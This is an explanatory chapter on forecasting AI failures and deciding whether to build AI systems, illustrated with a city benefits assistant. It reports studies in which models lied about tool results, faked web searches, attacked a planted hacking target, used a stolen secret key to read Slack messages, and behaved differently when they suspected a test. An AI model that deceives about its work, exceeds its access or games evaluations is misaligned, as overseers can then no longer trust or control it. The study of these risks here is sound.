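| A legal charity agrees to fund a challenge to an AI-drafted refusal | Courts may require independent decisions | Time a sample of decisions made without the draft, and check the exit clause |
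| A large employer announces that it will close | Applications may double | Stop the staff cuts and start training caseworkers |
| More than 5,000 applications arrive in each of three months | Applications are already rising | Borrow staff from the neighbouring city |

A sign has to come early enough for the response to work. The office normally gets about 4,200 applications a month, so the last sign in the table is hard to mistake. But if training a caseworker takes six months, the office can't wait for that sign to start training. The employer's announcement will cause more false alarms, since some of the workers will find other jobs, but the office may still prefer it because it comes earlier. Someone also has to be responsible for watching for the signs, and the manager should agree to the responses before there is a backlog.

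### Do scenarios improve decisions?

The most famous success with scenarios was at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues there wrote scenarios in which oil-producing countries forced up the price of oil. The price shot up in late 1973, and people have since credited the scenarios with helping Shell respond faster than its rivals. Much of the story comes from Wack's own 1985 account, and nobody can know how Shell would have done without the scenarios. Wack also wrote that the team's first scenarios had failed because they laid out the uncertainties without helping managers decide what to do.

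Experiments allow better comparisons, though the problems they use are easier. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) had management students work on a business case and found that scenario planning made them less susceptible to how the choice was framed and improved the quality of their decisions. But no company carried out those decisions, so the experiment can't show how they would have turned out.

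There is less evidence about how well scenarios work for AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends scenario analysis to companies that develop advanced AI, because it involves considering future developments and working forward to the risks. That is a reason to expect the technique to help, but not a measurement of whether it does. The story-writing studies recorded what people feared and how severe they thought it was, but didn't check any of this against later events.

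Tetlock's results suggest that scenarios can make people's probability estimates less accurate, while the student experiment suggests that they can improve choices. Both could be true, since a team can badly overestimate the chance of a court ruling and still be right to ask for the exit clause. The office can at least check easily whether the exercise had any effect, by writing down its plan before the exercise and comparing it with the contract it signs.

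## Predicting how often a model will misbehave

Scenarios can help the city negotiate a contract, but to decide how many caseworkers should check drafts, the city needs to know roughly how many drafts will be wrong. The methods described so far don't provide that number. An occurrence score in an FMEA is usually a guess, and a collection of past incidents records failures but not how many times the same system worked.

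A developer can run a language model thousands of times before release and count its failures. The count is a good forecast only if there are enough test cases and they resemble the real ones.

### Why hard tests give no rate

Testers usually pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the failure rate on such prompts can be far from the rate in ordinary use. Suppose the benefits office tests the assistant on 200 applications that caseworkers once got wrong, and it gets 30 of them wrong too. If it handles all other applications perfectly, that 15 percent failure rate would mean 150 wrong draft decisions a year when one application in 50 is that hard, and 1,500 when one in five is.

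*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often several of OpenAI's models misbehaved on deliberately hard prompts and in real ChatGPT conversations. On the hard prompts, GPT-5.2 produced harassment 19 percent of the time and forbidden sexual content 3.9 percent of the time. In real conversations, sexual content was more common than harassment, with 89 cases per 100,000 replies compared with 56. GPT-5.4 never gave unsafe help with non-violent crime on the hard prompts, but it did so about 11 times per 100,000 real replies.

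A very high failure rate can also mislead. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4 percent of the time. That rate is alarming, but it comes from hard hacking problems with a planted target, so it doesn't mean that the model attacks something in half of all its tasks.

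### The rule of three

Drawing test cases at random from real ones avoids selection bias, but a small sample can still miss a rare failure. Suppose the office runs the assistant on 10,000 of last year's applications, chosen at random, and finds no wrongful refusals. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So with 95 percent confidence, the true rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. At 50,000 applications a year, that could still mean up to 15 wrongful refusals.

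| Random tests without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Cases a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

The figures in the last two columns are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. To bring the limit down to one case a year, the office would have to test three years' worth of applications.

Drug researchers use this rule of three when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups. If only 300 of the office's 10,000 test applications came from people paid in cash, the limit for that group is 1 percent, so even if the assistant wrongly refused none of them in the test, it could still wrongly refuse one in every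 hundred such applicants.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the office's reviewers notice only half of all wrongful refusals, the limit doubles from 15 to 30 a year.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Companies that already run a popular chatbot have a large supply of realistic test cases in their users' past conversations. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, use these to simulate a release before it happens:

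1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, count how often it occurs, and freeze the results as forecasts.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and report how far off the forecasts were.

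The benefits office could do much the same with old applications, even before its first launch. If it replays 20,000 of them and the assistant misreads a weekly wage in 120, the office can forecast an error rate of 0.6 percent, or 300 misread wages in the first year, and anyone can check that forecast when the year ends.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. The conversations covered four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the rest concerned dishonesty, such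 as lying about what a tool had returned.

### What the simulation got right

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's older method, which compares models on hard prompts, covers only nine of the 20 behaviours. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and the older method in 7 (54 percent). The simulation's lead narrows when smaller changes are included, with 20 of 27 correct against 16 for the older method. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

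Concentrating on large changes is reasonable, but before release a developer has only the forecast to identify them. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more for eight behaviours, and only five of those moved in the predicted direction. The published percentages come from comparing simulations of both models, which should cancel some of the simulator's bias.

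OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 combinations of a behaviour and a model release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7.

But a high correlation is easy to get, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change since GPT-5.2.

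### Where it failed

Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against that assumption of no change, and found no overall gain. They scored each forecast by how probable it had made the observed number of cases. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It won on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

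| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful, because a developer who assumed no change would have missed a threefold rise. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something, was 21 times too low. A developer who relied on it would have thought the behaviour had almost disappeared when it had tripled.

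To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulator. Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the simulator's errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected.

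The team registered its first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and those forecasts did not significantly beat either rival method. It then improved the simulator and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. In the final comparison, the simulation did better than the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation because the comparison includes corrections the team made after seeing the results.

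The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a shorter record. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release, but OpenAI ran this test only afterwards. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Misbehaviour occurring in 3 of every 100,000 conversations should have appeared about 20 times, but the result is reassuring only if the search reliably detects new misbehaviour, and one past success is weak evidence that it does.

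### When a model recognises a test

Another reason to replay real conversations rather than write test prompts is that models often recognise written prompts as tests. A model may then behave better, or it may behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. For example, a model might misbehave in 1 percent of the cases it takes for real and in none of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 90 percent of the test prompts, the tests will show a misbehaviour rate of 0.1 percent. If it mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests, its rate in real use will be 0.95 percent, more than nine times as high.

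Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled as tests 5.4 percent of real conversations and, by OpenAI's figures, 5.1 percent of simulated ones. Similarly, its written reasoning included thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it in only 0.12 percent of real conversations, compared with 0.84 to 76 percent of the ordinary tests, depending on the test.

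Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one job, and the files will have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore used a second language model as a simulator to produce the tools' responses. To make these realistic, the team gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the extra material, the judge made this mistake only 11.6 percent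 of the time.

OpenAI used this kind of simulation before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, defined as behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's sessions, a user had asked it to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

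The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be luck, but it is harder to interpret because the models sometimes suspected a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned that possibility in 9.6 percent of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had mentioned it, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Leaving out those tasks helps, but it can't account for suspicions that a model doesn't write down, and OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning.

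Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction. The simulation is better evidence because Astra thought it was being tested much less often there, though still about 13 times as often as in the original sessions.

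### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 with recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

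This is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one, but not to tell which of two models misbehaves more often when their rates are close. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat was much less useful for predicting faults that depend on tools or long tasks. For the six behaviours most closely tied to such work, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. The old WildChat conversations contain hardly any such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

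Outsiders can also use WildChat to compare models from companies that would never share their users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. The resulting ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models that appeared in both.

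Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Everyday faults may occur alongside more dangerous ones, or Petri's overall score may also mostly reflect everyday faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the exercise with a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model and could have shared the bias.

A tenants' advice centre could try something similar with the benefits assistant by asking clients if it can reuse their old applications. It would need the city's permission to run the assistant, whereas anyone can buy access to most chatbots. If it tested 500 applications and found no wrongful refusals, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent by the rule of three, or 300 wrongful refusals a year.

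### Forecasting failures that no test produced

A test with no failures contains more information than the rule of three uses. Two prompts may both produce harmless replies in the test, even though one would produce a harmful reply once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A developer can estimate this probability by running the same query many times. If the unwanted behaviour is the output of one exact sentence, the developer can calculate the probability directly from the model.

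Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than a small test did. Jones and colleagues predict how much worse with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

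score = −log(−log p)

If the theory fits, the score that only one query in n exceeds follows a straight line for large n:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest test scores, then extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. Along this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the office worries that the assistant will print a tenant's full bank account number in a letter. Among 100 applications, the riskiest has a 0.01 percent chance of causing this each time the assistant drafts a letter. Among 1,000, the riskiest has a 0.1 percent chance. With logarithms to base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, so it should fall by another quarter at each step:

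| Applications | −log p | Chance for the riskiest application |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The office would also want to know the chance that the assistant prints an account number in at least one letter, which depends on all the applications together. If the chance were only 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 applications, the chance of it happening at least once would still be 63 percent.

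Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had 100,000 requests for each substance, so they could make forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and check them against the actual results for up to 90,000. Their forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

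The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. That difference may matter more for safety, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a model it should have fixed.

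Most of these tests measured the probability of one sentence, although a model could word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

Sampling whole replies takes a lot of computation when harmful ones are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a single query with fewer samples. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample replies from it, and weight each reply according to how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version gives harmful replies 20 percent of the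 time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers can estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 harmless replies would show only that the rate was probably below 0.6 percent.

### New uses, rare disasters and harms outside the reply

All these forecasts depend on people continuing to use the system much as they did in the sample. A new model may attract new uses, a new tool may create new ways to fail, and someone trying to misuse the model will adapt to its defences. Jones and colleagues didn't test any such changes. Williams and colleagues studied only chat models in the same series, so their results don't show how well the simulation would work for a model much more capable than its predecessors.

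Rates also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those months. A forecast based on recent conversations is therefore probably better than one based on a longer period, and a single week's figures are a poor test of its accuracy.

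Some failures are too rare to find by simulation. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything less common than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The benefits assistant would take 200 years to process ten million applications, so the office can reasonably give other risks priority. But a chatbot that handles a billion conversations a day would produce that failure about 100 times a day. Extrapolation might estimate the rate of such a rare failure, but Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. Developers still need testers who try to provoke the worst behaviour, even though this testing doesn't measure how often it occurs.

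Other harms don't appear in the assistant's replies. A grader could find every letter it drafts accurate and polite, but couldn't tell from the letters that landlords have started to demand them from prospective tenants. In *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) treat forecasting effects on society as a separate task from testing models. They call this forecasting central to risk assessment and very challenging, and suggest updating the forecasts with field tests and data on how people use the systems. The office could start by asking the advice centre every few months whether any landlord has asked a client for the letter.

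## Should the system be built?

A forecast that the benefits assistant will misread 300 wages a year doesn't tell the city whether to install it. People often argue about that decision as if it were one question, but it is really four:

- Can the system work?
- Is its aim acceptable?
- Is AI better than the alternatives?
- Do these particular builders have the right and the means to build and run it?

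A "no" to any of these questions is a reason not to build the system, even if the other answers are "yes". An accurate system can serve a bad aim, and a city with a good aim and a good model may have nobody to maintain the model.

### Can it work?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) argues that debates about AI ethics usually skip the question of whether a product works. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks. The paper sorts 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Engineers could have fixed many of the causes, such as bad data or a missing safety feature, but some of the systems were attempting impossible tasks.

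Some tasks are impossible because the data have no connection to what the system is supposed to predict. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal. Other tasks are impossible in practice because the necessary data don't exist. Raji and colleagues put predictive policing in this group, since nobody has accurate records of where all crimes occur. Their claim seems too broad for burglary and car theft, which victims mostly report.

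Some tasks that AI models failed at in 2022 may be easy now, but a stronger model still can't find an answer that isn't in the data, and it won't help if the developer has chosen the wrong thing to predict. *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second problem from child welfare. Caseworkers had to judge whether a child was in immediate danger, but their AI tool predicted whether the child would eventually be placed outside the home.

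The benefits assistant passes this test. The documents usually contain the household's income, the scheme has written rules, and an experienced caseworker can tell whether a draft is right. An extra feature meant to detect dishonesty from the tone of a tenant's letter would probably fail it.

### Is the aim acceptable?

Some aims are wrong however well the system works, as critics say of software that classifies people by gender. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole class of systems. They use "predictive optimization" for machine learning that predicts something about a person's future so that someone can make a decision about that person. Courts use such systems to set bail, and employers use them to choose whom to interview. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections:

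| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting a higher bail because a defendant may reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely |
| Developers can't measure what they really care about | A tool for finding patients with the greatest medical needs predicted their costs instead |
| The training data don't match the place of use | In some areas that used a bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data |
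| Nobody can predict people's lives very accurately | A sepsis warning system performed much worse in an outside study than its maker had claimed |
| Technical fixes don't remove unfairness between groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after critics found racial bias in a similar one |
| People can't effectively challenge the decisions | The Dutch authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud |
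| People adapt to the system | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed sooner |

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how they avoid these problems instead of leaving critics to prove harm. They examined eight systems in detail and found at least partial evidence of every problem in each. They chose those eight from 47 for being especially consequential, so the result is a weaker guide to the rest.

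Several of the objections also apply to human decisions. A judge who sets bail is guessing what the defendant will do, and nobody can check that guess against what would have happened if the judge had decided differently. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is often inconsistent and biased. Their objections are a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but don't show that a judge would decide better without the software.

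The benefits assistant falls outside this class because it applies rules to a household's present circumstances. Wang and colleagues say that a system isn't legitimate just because it falls outside their definition. The assistant would meet the definition if the city added a model to predict which tenants will fail to report a new job next year, and withheld their payments on that basis.

### Is AI better than the alternatives?

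In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Baumer and Silberman suggested three questions for designers who suspect that a technology may be inappropriate: whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would work as well, whether the technology would cause more harm than the situation it is meant to improve, and whether it solves a version of the problem suited to computers rather than the problem itself.

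One of Baumer and Silberman's examples is a proposal to put temperature sensors in a garden to find the warm spots for tomatoes. Gardeners have found these spots without sensors for centuries, and a neighbour could probably tell you where they are. In another case, researchers designed a handheld device for taking notes in church, and worshippers worried that using it would disturb their inner stillness. The example for the third question is carbon calculators, which can compare the emissions of two cars but don't encourage anyone to consider a bicycle.

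The benefits office should therefore compare the assistant with the best other use of the same money, rather than with doing nothing. If 15,000 of its 50,000 applications arrive with a document missing, and chasing each document takes a caseworker 20 minutes, that work takes 5,000 hours a year, as much time as the assistant would save. A clearer form that halved the number of missing documents would save 2,500 hours without the risk of misreading an applicant's wages. The office might still want the assistant afterwards, but the smaller backlog would be a weaker reason to build it.

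Baumer and Silberman weren't arguing against technology, and one of their closing recommendations is "Don't Stop Building." They also wanted designers to publish the alternatives they abandoned and explain why. This would help the next city considering a system, which would otherwise see only what other cities bought.

### Do these builders have the right and the means?

A system that would be fine for one organisation to use can be a mistake for another. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams that foreign students took for British visas. It classed 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. Raji and colleagues report that the Home Office, which was responsible for the visas, had no expertise to check these results and started cancelling visas without first asking for an expert opinion.

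An organisation also needs people who can overrule the system. Idaho used a formula to set limits on care for people with developmental disabilities. The state had discarded two thirds of the records behind the formula because of errors. Staff who heard appeals told people that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise".

An organisation's right to build a system depends partly on the law, which requires some organisations to assess the system first. It also depends on whether the people affected have had any say. Their say matters more at the benefits office than at a shop whose customers can leave, because a tenant can't take her claim to a different city. To show that it has the means to run the assistant, the office should be able to name the person who will retest it after each update and the budget that will pay for this in year four.

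### The Situate AI Guidebook

In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) give public agencies a procedure for discussing such questions before anyone builds a system. They developed it over eight months with 32 people from four American agencies and three community advocacy groups. Some of the agencies had already switched off AI tools that failed. One developer recalled managers who wanted a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any, as "this cool thing we could do", although it would have produced more referrals than the agency could investigate.

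The guidebook has 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the organisation would govern the tool. At ten minutes each, they would take 22 hours. The guidebook therefore recommends one or two from each group, which leaves 19 on goals, and lets participants swap in others. An agency could use it in four stages:

1. A facilitator picks the topics and invites people who know about them. Data questions may need only technical staff, while questions about society need caseworkers and lawyers too.
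2. The group discusses the questions. The facilitator records disagreements and anything the group doesn't yet know.
3. The facilitator writes a report with the recommendation, the reasons for it, the remaining tasks and the main arguments against it. The group may have to meet again once someone has done those tasks.
4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments in person and online, and tells people what it will do about them.

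The benefits office might get answers like these to some of the questions:

| Question, in short | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What evidence is there that the problem exists and that technology could help? | The backlog is four months long, but nobody has measured how much of it comes from missing documents |
| If the tool did its job perfectly, what problems might that cause elsewhere? | Refusals would go out while payslips were still in the post room |
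| Can the people affected take legal action? | They can appeal, but the advice centre has a six-week waiting list |
| Has the meaning of the data changed over time? | The scheme changed its definition of income four years ago, so older decisions follow the wrong rule |
| Who would ideally monitor the tool, and who actually will? | Ideally a rules officer, an analyst and a tenant adviser; actually one manager, on Fridays |

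The report might then recommend redesigning the form now and deciding about the assistant in six months. The remaining tasks would be to measure the cause of the backlog and find money for an analyst. The facilitator would record the finance officer's view, under "arguments against", that six more months of backlog will also hurt tenants. The group doesn't have to settle that disagreement. Kawakami and colleagues first planned to require a consensus, but participants told them this was impractical and unnecessary.

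The frontline staff with the most to say may not say it in front of their managers. One frontline worker suggested making attendance compulsory, so that participants aren't self-selected, and letting frontline staff meet separately first and bring their concerns in writing. Tenants are in a weaker position than staff because the guidebook is for discussions within an agency, and the public mostly comes in at the fourth stage, after staff have made a recommendation.

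Nobody has yet shown that agencies make better decisions with the guidebook, though the four agencies planned to explore it in pilots. A manager who has already promised the mayor an AI system could hold the workshop and ignore the report. Other toolkits share this weakness. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) reviewed 27 toolkits for AI ethics and found that few gave any guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation. Outside assessors would be harder to ignore. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for them that begins with the value a system is meant to provide, and reports a trial on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The early results were encouraging, but they come from only two systems and six interviews with experts.

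### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the office has been through the questions and still can't tell whether caseworkers will keep checking the drafts. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they will, in which case the assistant gains the city 10, in units of £100,000. If they don't, wrong decisions lose it 50. Building now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2

Dropping the idea is worth 0, so the city should drop it, even though the assistant would probably succeed.

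A pilot changes this. If it costs 1 and always reveals the bad case, the city builds only in the good case, and the plan is worth 7. Real pilots miss things. Caseworkers may check carefully because they know someone is watching, and the first appeals may arrive after the pilot has ended. If the pilot catches only half of the bad cases, the city still has a 10 percent chance of losing 50:

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
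|---|---|---|
| Drop the idea | | 0 |
| Build now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 | −2 |
| Pilot that catches every bad case | 0.8 × 10 − 1 | 7 |
| Pilot that catches half of them | 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 | 2 |
| Pilot that catches half and also stops a quarter of the good cases | 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 | 0 |
| Pilot, then build whatever it shows | −2 − 1 | −3 |

If the pilot raises no false alarms, it has to catch more than 30 percent of bad cases to be better than dropping the idea. Its results also have to be able to change the decision. Raji and colleagues mention that New York's transport authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 percent. Before the pilot starts, the benefits office should write down which results would stop the project.

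The calculation adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Suppose that in the bad case the city would bear only 10 of the 50 in losses, and tenants would bear the other 40 in lost homes and unpaid rent. If the city counts only its own gains and losses, building now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. A finance director who looked only at the budget would approve the assistant at once and see little need for a pilot.

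It also lets a large enough saving outweigh any harm. If tenants have a right to have a person consider their case, the city can't justify violating it by processing claims faster. It has to rule out any plan that violates the right before comparing the rest. This applies to the pilot too, since it affects real tenants.

Finally, an eviction is hard to undo, and the table includes no extra weight for that. It also leaves out the option of waiting. The city could reconsider the idea next year with a better model and results from another city. Waiting is worth more than 0 if the city expects to learn something, so the case for building now is weaker than it looks from the table.

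### Arguments for going ahead

A common reply to anyone who suggests not building a system is that others will build it anyway:

1. If we don't build it, someone else will.
2. The harm will then happen whether or not we take part.
3. So refusing achieves nothing, and it makes things worse if the others are less careful.

The first premise is false for the benefits office, because nobody else can decide the city's housing claims. It is more plausible for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but rivals in the United States and China are developing similar systems.

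Even so, the leader can affect how fast the others build. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from American ones. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and less valuable algorithms to steal. This undermines the second premise even if Chinese companies wouldn't stop, because harm that comes later gives people longer to prepare. The claim to be more careful than the others also needs evidence, since every company can make it, and if they all act on it they will race each other.

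Another argument is that people also die or suffer when a system isn't built. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. It's true that doing nothing isn't neutral. Suppose 20 families a year lose their homes while they wait for the benefits office to decide. If the assistant would save 15 of those homes but cause 5 other families to lose theirs through wrongful refusals, evictions would fall from 20 a year to 10. A councillor who mentioned only the wrongful refusals would leave out the 15 families who would keep their homes.

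But the comparison has to include the alternatives. If temporary caseworkers would save 12 families and harm none, they are the better choice. Delaying the system also loses less than never building it, since waiting a year for a pilot gives up only one year of the assistant's benefits. And people should ask for as much evidence of the benefits as of the harms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

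Developers can often fix a system's problems after release, as its supporters also argue, and a developer who waited for a perfect system would never release anything. But relying on later fixes works only if someone notices the problem and the victims can recover. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud, and Kawakami and colleagues report that it was in use for over two years before the agency realised that more than 90 percent of its accusations were false. Brian Russell, whom it accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

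Collingridge's warning that control becomes harder with time also applies here. "We can fix it later" is a good argument only for faults that the office would detect quickly, could afford to correct and could compensate people for. A confusing letter meets all three conditions, unlike a wrongful eviction.

### Why organisations stop

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied organisations that decided against a system. They distinguish non-development, which is deciding not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, which is deciding to stop building or using one. They don't assume either is good, since an organisation can drop a useful system because it ran out of money.

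Chappidi and Singh first searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems. Organisations had stopped 85 percent of these only after deployment, and ethical concerns had played a part in 81 of the 91. They then surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI, and collected 17 more cases. In 12 of them the organisation had abandoned the system, and in the other 5 the respondent thought it should have. Ethical concerns played a part in only 3 of the 17. Practical reasons, such as poor data, lack of money or a change in priorities, were more common.

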